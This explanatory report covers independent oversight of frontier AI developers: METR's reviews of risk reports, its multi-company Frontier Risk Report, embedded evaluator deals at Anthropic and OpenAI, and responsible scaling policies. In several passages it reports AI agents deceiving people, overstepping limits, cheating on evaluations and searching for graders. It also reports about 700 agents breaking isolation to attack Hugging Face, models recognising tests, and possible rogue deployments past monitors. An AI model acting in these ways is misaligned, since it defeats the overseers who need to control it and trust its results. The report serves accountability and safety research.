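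Their confidentiality agreement then gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. METR understood informally that the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve its conclusions, and Anthropic changed nothing. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was very low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might have learned to pursue bad aims without putting them into words, and that Anthropic's tests might have missed this. Anthropic largely agreed with METR's review and with a parallel one by an internal team. It published without waiting to settle the remaining disagreements.

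### Two critical reviews in 2026

The next review took about a month. METR received the risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February and got a revised report on 3 March. This time it wrote separate reviews of the original and revised reports and published both on 12 March (METR, 2026). Two significant issues and six minor ones appear only in the review of the original, so readers can see what Anthropic changed in response to criticism.

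According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic made five redactions, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR thought all five were defensible, but that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. METR also reworded one of its own minor criticisms because the original wording revealed too much about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor.

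The agreement also gave Anthropic a general right to veto publication. METR said the process was still a pilot and that in future it wanted the company to be able only to make redactions. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if a veto had stopped it from appearing.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but had doubts about the evidence. The model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic also told METR privately that one experiment, on whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's score and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected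 errors.

METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. METR had this evidence only because the review came after the release, too late to inform the decision to release the model.

METR was much more critical in its next review, which examined whether Opus 4.6 could contribute to a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company had asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

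Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic revealed in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The public statement was therefore inaccurate, and readers relying on the published report could not have known.

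METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It based this judgement on its own tests and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, of Opus 4.6 substantially automating a dangerous field of science. METR again wrote two reviews. The second took into account corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and METR (2026) advised readers to use the first.

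Anthropic had the same right of veto and asked for no redactions. It is reassuring that Anthropic did not block a review in which METR called the company's main evidence inadequate, but outsiders cannot know whether METR would have written a harsher one without the veto.

METR also tests some models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, before their release, which at least gives the developer a chance to act on the results. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions another pre-deployment evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose cheating prevented METR from making a robust estimate of its time horizon.

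### The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026

Reviews of single models leave out much of what happens inside a company, where staff may use more capable agents than the public can. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy, helped negotiate the agreements for the assessment. It describes the report, which is over 300 pages long, as the first independent assessment of its kind to cover several companies.

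Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chain of thought. The companies also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how employees used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Anthropic, by contrast, could veto publication of the reviews of its risk reports.

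METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When a computer could easily check progress, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions.

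To assess the agents' motives, METR gathered incidents from public documents, the companies' private reports and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly gone beyond what the user wanted and how much it had done to conceal this. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

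To assess opportunity, METR examined how the companies monitored their agents. The monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it had weaknesses. METR still thought monitoring an agent's reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

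METR openly described the concessions it made to companies in the pilot. Any company could leave for any reason, without public notice, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves, and METR told readers about this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Some details that supported METR's main claims were left out without an explicit note.

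METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced the design of the process and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite conspicuous comparisons between companies.

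METR stood by its conclusions despite these concessions. A reader who commented on its summary thought the admissions might be the most important part, because they showed that METR needs the companies more than they need METR. The most troubling concession is that a company could leave silently. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company started the process and left, and METR had to decide which redactions to contest knowing that a dissatisfied company could withdraw. Because METR avoided comparing the companies, it also didn't reveal whether one was taking much greater risks than the others, which a regulator or customer would especially want to know.

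### What outside assessment is for and how far to trust it

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, lists three purposes for third-party assessment. It can confirm that a developer's own evaluation was sound by repeating tests or checking the reasoning. It can strengthen the evidence by testing the model with different methods. It can also supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mainly served the first purpose, and its pre-deployment tests mainly serve the second.

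The Forum sees outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal safety work, not a replacement for it. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment should go. This makes sense for helping a developer that wants to find its own mistakes, but it is much less useful to someone who doubts that the developer wants to find them.

Because of that doubt, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify companies' claims and practices, choose their own methods and examine the company as a whole. An accurate test of one model can still mislead, because the company may be running a riskier model elsewhere or may change the tested system's tools and filters the following week. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a partial view as the whole.

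Their paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At each level, auditors get the access of the level below, plus more.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What it could still miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a system, its chain of thought and some non-public information | Any intentional concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | Already |
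| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's inner workings, internal records and interviews across the company | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, with authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception or compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, several audit teams and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

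At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather directly, but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. AAL-4 is meant to withstand determined cheating, and the paper suggests it could one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety. An audit is estimated to cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the top two levels, though these estimates are very uncertain.

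In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level then in practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect more work if companies followed this advice. Not every author endorses every claim in the paper.

The 2023 pilots probably fall short even of AAL-1, because the testers had little non-public information and could not tell outsiders what they found. The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2. METR saw unredacted arguments and internal records, as an AAL-2 auditor would, but it relied heavily on what Anthropic told it.

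The Frontier Risk Report falls between the two levels. It covered whole companies and included METR's own tests of their internal models, but the assessment window was one month and METR depended on the companies for important facts about training. The silent exit also conflicts with the paper's advice that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason. If a company had left the pilot, the public would not have known, and so could not have drawn any conclusions from the refusal.

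### Testing without the developer's consent

An evaluator can avoid these conditions by testing models that are available to the public. METR did this with DeepSeek and Qwen models, and most third-party assessments of AI rely on public products and information. The evaluator can then publish without asking the developer. But public access rarely includes the raw chain of thought or a version without safeguards, and it never includes the models a company keeps for its own staff. Outsiders also can't tell whether the company has softened or withheld bad results from its own tests.

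Testing without permission carries legal risks too. Companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to bypass a model's safeguards, but a researcher has to try to bypass them to check whether they work. The company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Researchers have therefore proposed a safe harbour, a promise in law or company policy not to punish people who test AI systems in good faith and follow agreed rules.

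The idea had wide support at an October 2024 workshop, according to Stanford HAI's summary, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing legal protections cover software security research and would need to extend explicitly to problems such as bias and harmful outputs. He also said that real examples of researchers being deterred would help make the case, which suggests that advocates did not yet have many.

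Researchers protected from lawsuits would still have to decide what to do with their findings. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop that software security has established rules for reporting flaws but AI does not. If many other companies have built a flawed model into their products, it isn't clear whom a researcher should tell first.

The safe harbour was still a recommendation more than a year later. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues urged governments and developers to adopt targeted safe harbours, provided that researchers follow established best practices and the protection leaves no gap in liability for harm. Even a generous safe harbour would protect only the testing of systems that researchers can already access, and would not oblige a company to show them an unreleased model.

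## Incident investigations and evaluators placed inside companies

An evaluator who tests a finished model sees nothing of its training and little of how staff use it before release. In January 2025, METR argued that testing AI models shortly before public deployment does not adequately manage the risk, because models can be dangerous earlier. By autumn 2026, METR and other evaluators were asking to work inside the companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to allow this.

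### Why evaluators asked to come inside

An AI agent can do harm before it is released, as soon as its developer runs it on a networked computer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests. A check that only determines whether a model may be released does not address the risks of this kind of internal use.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access because models can recognise tests and behave better in them. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Apollo's chief executive (Hobbhahn, 2025), puts the rate of test awareness at 1% to 2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for getting results. These figures come from different models, so they don't establish a trend. Some models searched for the program that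 would score them and reasoned about what the grader would reward.

An evaluator inside the company can use evidence that doesn't come from a test, such as logs of the agents' everyday work. Training records are also useful because unwanted behaviour can start in training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI on this problem. As reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. Someone with only the final model might find this behaviour but would struggle to tell which part of the training had rewarded it.

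Apollo Research accepts that developers know their own training runs far better than outsiders can. But it argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that those skills don't set one company's products apart from another's. An outside group could develop these skills and use them at several developers. It could examine secret material and publish only its conclusion, which would make a developer's claims more credible without helping competitors. Apollo adds that this works only if such reviews become normal practice across companies.

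In September 2026, Apollo went further and argued that outside testing isn't meaningful without embedded evaluators. Apollo is a business that expects demand for its testing to grow, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But METR, a non-profit, has asked for much the same access.

When only a conclusion is published, readers have to take it on trust, so they need to know who chose the evaluator, what the company withheld, and whether the company could have stopped publication.

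METR had already tried shorter projects on companies' internal systems. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks red-teaming part of Anthropic's agent monitoring and security systems (attacking them to find weaknesses). In October, METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research. In both exercises, the outsiders found vulnerabilities that the companies' own teams had missed, which is good evidence that inside access is useful even when only one or two people have it for a few weeks.

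### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

On 28 July 2026, about two weeks after the break-in, METR published an outline of how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. It covered the questions they should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. OpenAI then let in a team of three to examine what its agents had done. Two came from METR, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

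The team at first had only two days on site, according to the magazine Mother Jones. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, for a total of six days. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators thought the attack's main aim was to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

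The three people could not read all of this during their six days at OpenAI, because each would have had to get through nearly 3,900 messages and files a day. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability they considered significantly worse than those of human researchers. Greenblatt said afterwards that the agents' analyses were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said that researchers lack good ways to understand what AI agents are doing, and why, when many of them work together.

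These limits make the investigators' account of the agents' aims less certain than their account of how many agents took part. A simple program can count messages, and a person can check the count. Deciding what 700 agents were trying to achieve takes judgement, and the investigators had told readers not to expect good judgement from the tools they used. Their account of the aims is still plausible, since models in other tests have also looked for the scoring program.

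The investigation also covered only one incident. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest that allegation in court, but if the number is even roughly right, outsiders have examined only a small part of what went wrong.

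In October, METR proposed a much wider kind of study, which it called an alignment assessment. It would survey misaligned behaviour across a developer's agents and try to establish the worst outcomes those agents could plausibly cause, which would take more than six days on site. Ideally, the evaluators would have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

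### The pledges and the dispute over publication

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His proposals included bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for its competitors.

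Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on the same day to match the commitment. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. The phrase is vague because an accountant and a safety researcher are both employees but don't see the same things. The promise means little unless evaluators get the same access as employees who work on risk.

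OpenAI gave more detail ten days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. OpenAI wanted time to fix any problems the assessors found before they published them. That delay is sensible for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a company ignored a warning, which would be of no use to them.

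At the end of September, both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. They still had to agree terms with the evaluators. In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear that the findings would reveal trade secrets.

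NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a later Reuters story, explains the difficulty, which is that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be evidence about how risky a model is. For example, a competitor would want the method that made a new model better at research, and an evaluator may need it to estimate what the next model will be able to do.

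One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. This matters because evaluators often don't know what to ask for, and a researcher's passing remark about an odd test may be more useful to them than documents.

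Anthropic had a general veto over METR's earlier reviews, but it can no longer veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute those redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

Accounts differ on the restrictions covering customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture (the design of the model itself). NDTV says METR can't see them, while UA.News says Anthropic can remove them from METR's reports. The difference is important for architecture because METR's confidence in monitoring depends on today's most advanced models having to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks. A new design could change that, and an evaluator who couldn't see the design would have to find out through tests or take the company's word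 for it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the arrangement. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this information and share their conclusions. Anthropic says they need to be experts in how tests can go wrong and to be independent, which rules out holding shares in the company they assess.

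Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

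SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards. Accenture is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator, and Anthropic has had early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. For now, only one organisation can publish without permission. Evaluators hoping to move up from the lowest tier also have a reason not to annoy Anthropic.

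### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Goodfire is a company that researches interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out general protocols for all four, including rules on disputes, conversations with employees and a disclosure period before publication. Each assessor has its own task and terms.

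Apollo has a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months. It is studying subversion, which here means an attempt by a model to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned or under control. Apollo will assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert these methods;
- strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
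- the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

These claims support one another. The tests may find nothing because the model recognised them as tests, so the records of internal use provide a check. Those records are reassuring only if OpenAI could have detected an attempt at sabotage. If a model could plan sabotage without leaving a trace in its reasoning, the absence of known attempts would be much weaker evidence.

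Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo has also secured what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it explain publicly the conditions it worked under and how they limited its findings.

The rules for conversations with staff are stricter. According to terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Apollo can't publish anything based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week. If the logs didn't show this and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it couldn't report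 the monitoring gap. The rule protects OpenAI from office rumours, but it also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish the kind of information that interviews are best at producing.

METR's task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can examine versions of the model saved at different points in training, transcripts of the model's behaviour and records from the monitoring system. METR sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this work is narrower than the alignment assessment METR proposed in October. The two have tentatively agreed on a second, broader study of monitoring but haven't settled its scope.

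Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms. Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December, with access to a few models and their raw chain of thought. At least one of these models is for internal use only. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and it will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

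Transluce controls the text of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because the case for putting evaluators inside companies rests largely on the risks from such models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management will at least see them, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee. Transluce plans a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks.

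Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find faults and improve alignment. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it serves the company's engineers rather than providing oversight of the company.

| Arrangement | Access | Conversations with staff | Duration | Redaction and publication |
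|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Under way by 15 October 2026 | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute |
| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | None listed among the access for this task | First phase, announced 16 November 2026 | OpenAI's general protocol, with a disclosure period before publication |
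| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Four months | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected alignment tests and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI provides to give context | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
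| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models, including during training | Works with OpenAI's researchers | First phase, announced 16 November 2026 | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Shortly before these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report. Two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. That reason doesn't show what the researchers shared or whether OpenAI had good reason to dismiss them.

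One of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why these talks were necessary, since Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. All three criticised the November terms, which they said would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted.

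These three former employees knew from experience how an outside investigation at OpenAI works, though their dispute with the company means they are not neutral witnesses. Their dismissals for sharing information may also discourage other employees from telling an assessor about a problem, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. Mowshowitz makes this point too. The rule about approved staff adds to the problem, since an employee who isn't on the list can't have a substantive conversation with Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge.

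### Criticism of the arrangements

Some critics think the teams are too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own tests, so some things will go unreviewed. He said that in audits of large computer systems, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach but provide no real assurance about the rest.

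Anthropic had compared its arrangement to placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Krell answered that big banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. The comparison is also weak because a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. Krell still regarded the access as a real step forward, and John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week.

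A small team can do useful work if it picks a narrow question, such as whether a particular monitor catches a particular kind of sabotage. It can't vouch for a whole company, and readers should be suspicious if anyone cites its work as though it did.

Experts told Reuters that they were also concerned about independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. OpenAI must also approve individual Transluce staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest concerns. These checks are reasonable, but a company could use them to keep out a persistent critic. OpenAI picked METR even though METR's last investigation of the company was embarrassing, which suggests that it hasn't simply chosen friendly assessors. But METR has much less freedom under the new terms than it asked for in its October proposal.

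The sharpest complaint about OpenAI is that it hasn't kept Altman's promise. Transluce itself says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees "help you find your blind spots," but that only two of the four assessors seemed to be really allowed to talk to them. She said that none had access to Slack, where staff talk to one another.

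Mother Jones objects that an investigation can't be truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the assessors' own announcements confirm most of the restrictions the magazine describes.

Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. This seems right, since METR is studying one training run, Transluce studies a set of tests, Goodfire studies the insides of models, and Apollo studies how models behave and how that behaviour is monitored. If managers overruled a safety team to meet a launch date, none of the four organisations would be responsible for finding out.

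OpenAI replied that the industry doesn't yet have standards for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for checking its safety claims.

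The lack of standards explains why the first projects are short and differ so much from one another, but not why OpenAI's assessors got less than METR had obtained from Anthropic a month earlier. At least one working example of such an agreement already existed by then. Even so, several critics think the projects are worth doing. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the scope of METR's study extremely narrow, but thought the collaborations were a reasonable first step towards better ones. Mowshowitz also welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to let them in.

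### What evaluators have published from inside

The most substantial results come from a project that began before Amodei's essay. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR for the work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the project is separate from the company's pledge on embedded evaluators, though it shows why he thinks they are a good idea.

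The resulting assessment of AI research at Anthropic appeared on 5 November. METR's best estimate was that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) in Anthropic's internal capability index.

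Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this gap might exist because the earlier scores for Anthropic's models were too low, or because those models are less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. An acceleration therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with AI as without it, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Their estimates came from interviews and informal Slack polls, and METR's 2025 trial showed how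 unreliable such self-reports can be.

The assessment also revealed that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Evaluators had wanted to work inside companies to get this kind of information.

METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic's redactions let readers check very little of the reasoning. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

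McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat, he argued that revealing exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would also show others how to go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. The safety argument is serious, but it supports the same redactions as Anthropic's commercial interest does, so an outsider can't tell which of the two was the reason for any particular redaction.

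METR also used its access to review Anthropic's account of these risks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but adds that those models may plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement because the terms of its access let it state its conclusions even where Anthropic withheld the evidence. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stands in relation to its safety policy.

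METR had published another review on 20 October, covering the part of the same risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Its red-teaming of OpenAI's monitoring system appeared two days later. OpenAI's November agreements will take longer to produce results, as Transluce's six weeks run into January 2027 and Apollo's four months should end in the spring.

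## How METR's proposal became company policy and how other groups check it

The early warning threshold that METR thought Anthropic's models may have crossed comes from a frontier safety policy, a developer's published plan that ties stronger safeguards to stated levels of dangerous capability. METR had proposed this type of document three years earlier, in September 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. It explained how such plans should work and called them responsible scaling policies, a name Anthropic still uses for its own.

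"Scaling" here means making AI systems more capable by any method, including better tools and prompts as well as larger models. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks a developer to state in advance which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go on. A good policy has five parts:

- limits, meaning the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe;
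- protections, meaning the safeguards needed to contain the risk;
- evaluation, meaning procedures that catch early warning signs promptly;
- response, meaning a readiness to pause if capabilities pass the limits and the protections can't catch up quickly;
- accountability, meaning ways for others to verify and criticise what the company does, and to stop it from changing the policy in a rush.

METR hoped its proposal would appeal both to people who feared a catastrophe and to people who thought that fear premature, because development would continue until dangerous capabilities appeared and then halt. This works only if the tests are accurate, and METR warned that people might fail to build tests that caught the warning signs without constant false alarms.

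METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. A month after publication, it edited the page to clarify that it didn't intend these policies to replace regulation, because some readers feared that others would take them that way.

### One threshold in theory and in practice

METR's example of a threshold concerns biological weapons. Someone with enough expertise could probably build one already, so the worry is that a model could supply that expertise, for instance by guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. The developer commits to testing its models for this ability. If a model has it, the developer must prevent users, including its own staff, from getting the model's help with a weapon, and must prevent thieves from stealing the weights and running the model without restrictions.

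A developer that can't prevent misuse must not deploy the model, even internally. One that can't prevent theft of the weights must secure them as well as possible and avoid developing further models with this ability until its security is good enough. That pause could hold back medical research, since a model that knows enough biology to be dangerous is also likely to be useful there.

Anthropic's policy turned METR's proposal into AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards required for more capable models. Level 3 mainly addresses chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with fairly modest resources and expertise. To meet it, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It switched on the Level 3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop stronger protections, as METR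 had intended.

The tests turned out to be the weak part. Anthropic's models began passing most of its quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

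Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. That protected its own model, but it gave other companies and governments little reason to act, because Anthropic couldn't tell them that a model had definitely crossed the threshold.

### From one company to twelve

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's explanation appeared. METR had already been consulting several parties about the idea. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework.

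In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies. They agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks, add the necessary safeguards and develop safety frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), of the sixteen, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies.

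METR has updated that comparison several times. Its December edition, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counts four more signatories and twelve companies with published policies. The twelve were the first three plus Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. The policies generally set out how a company will evaluate its models for severe risks and reduce those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices.

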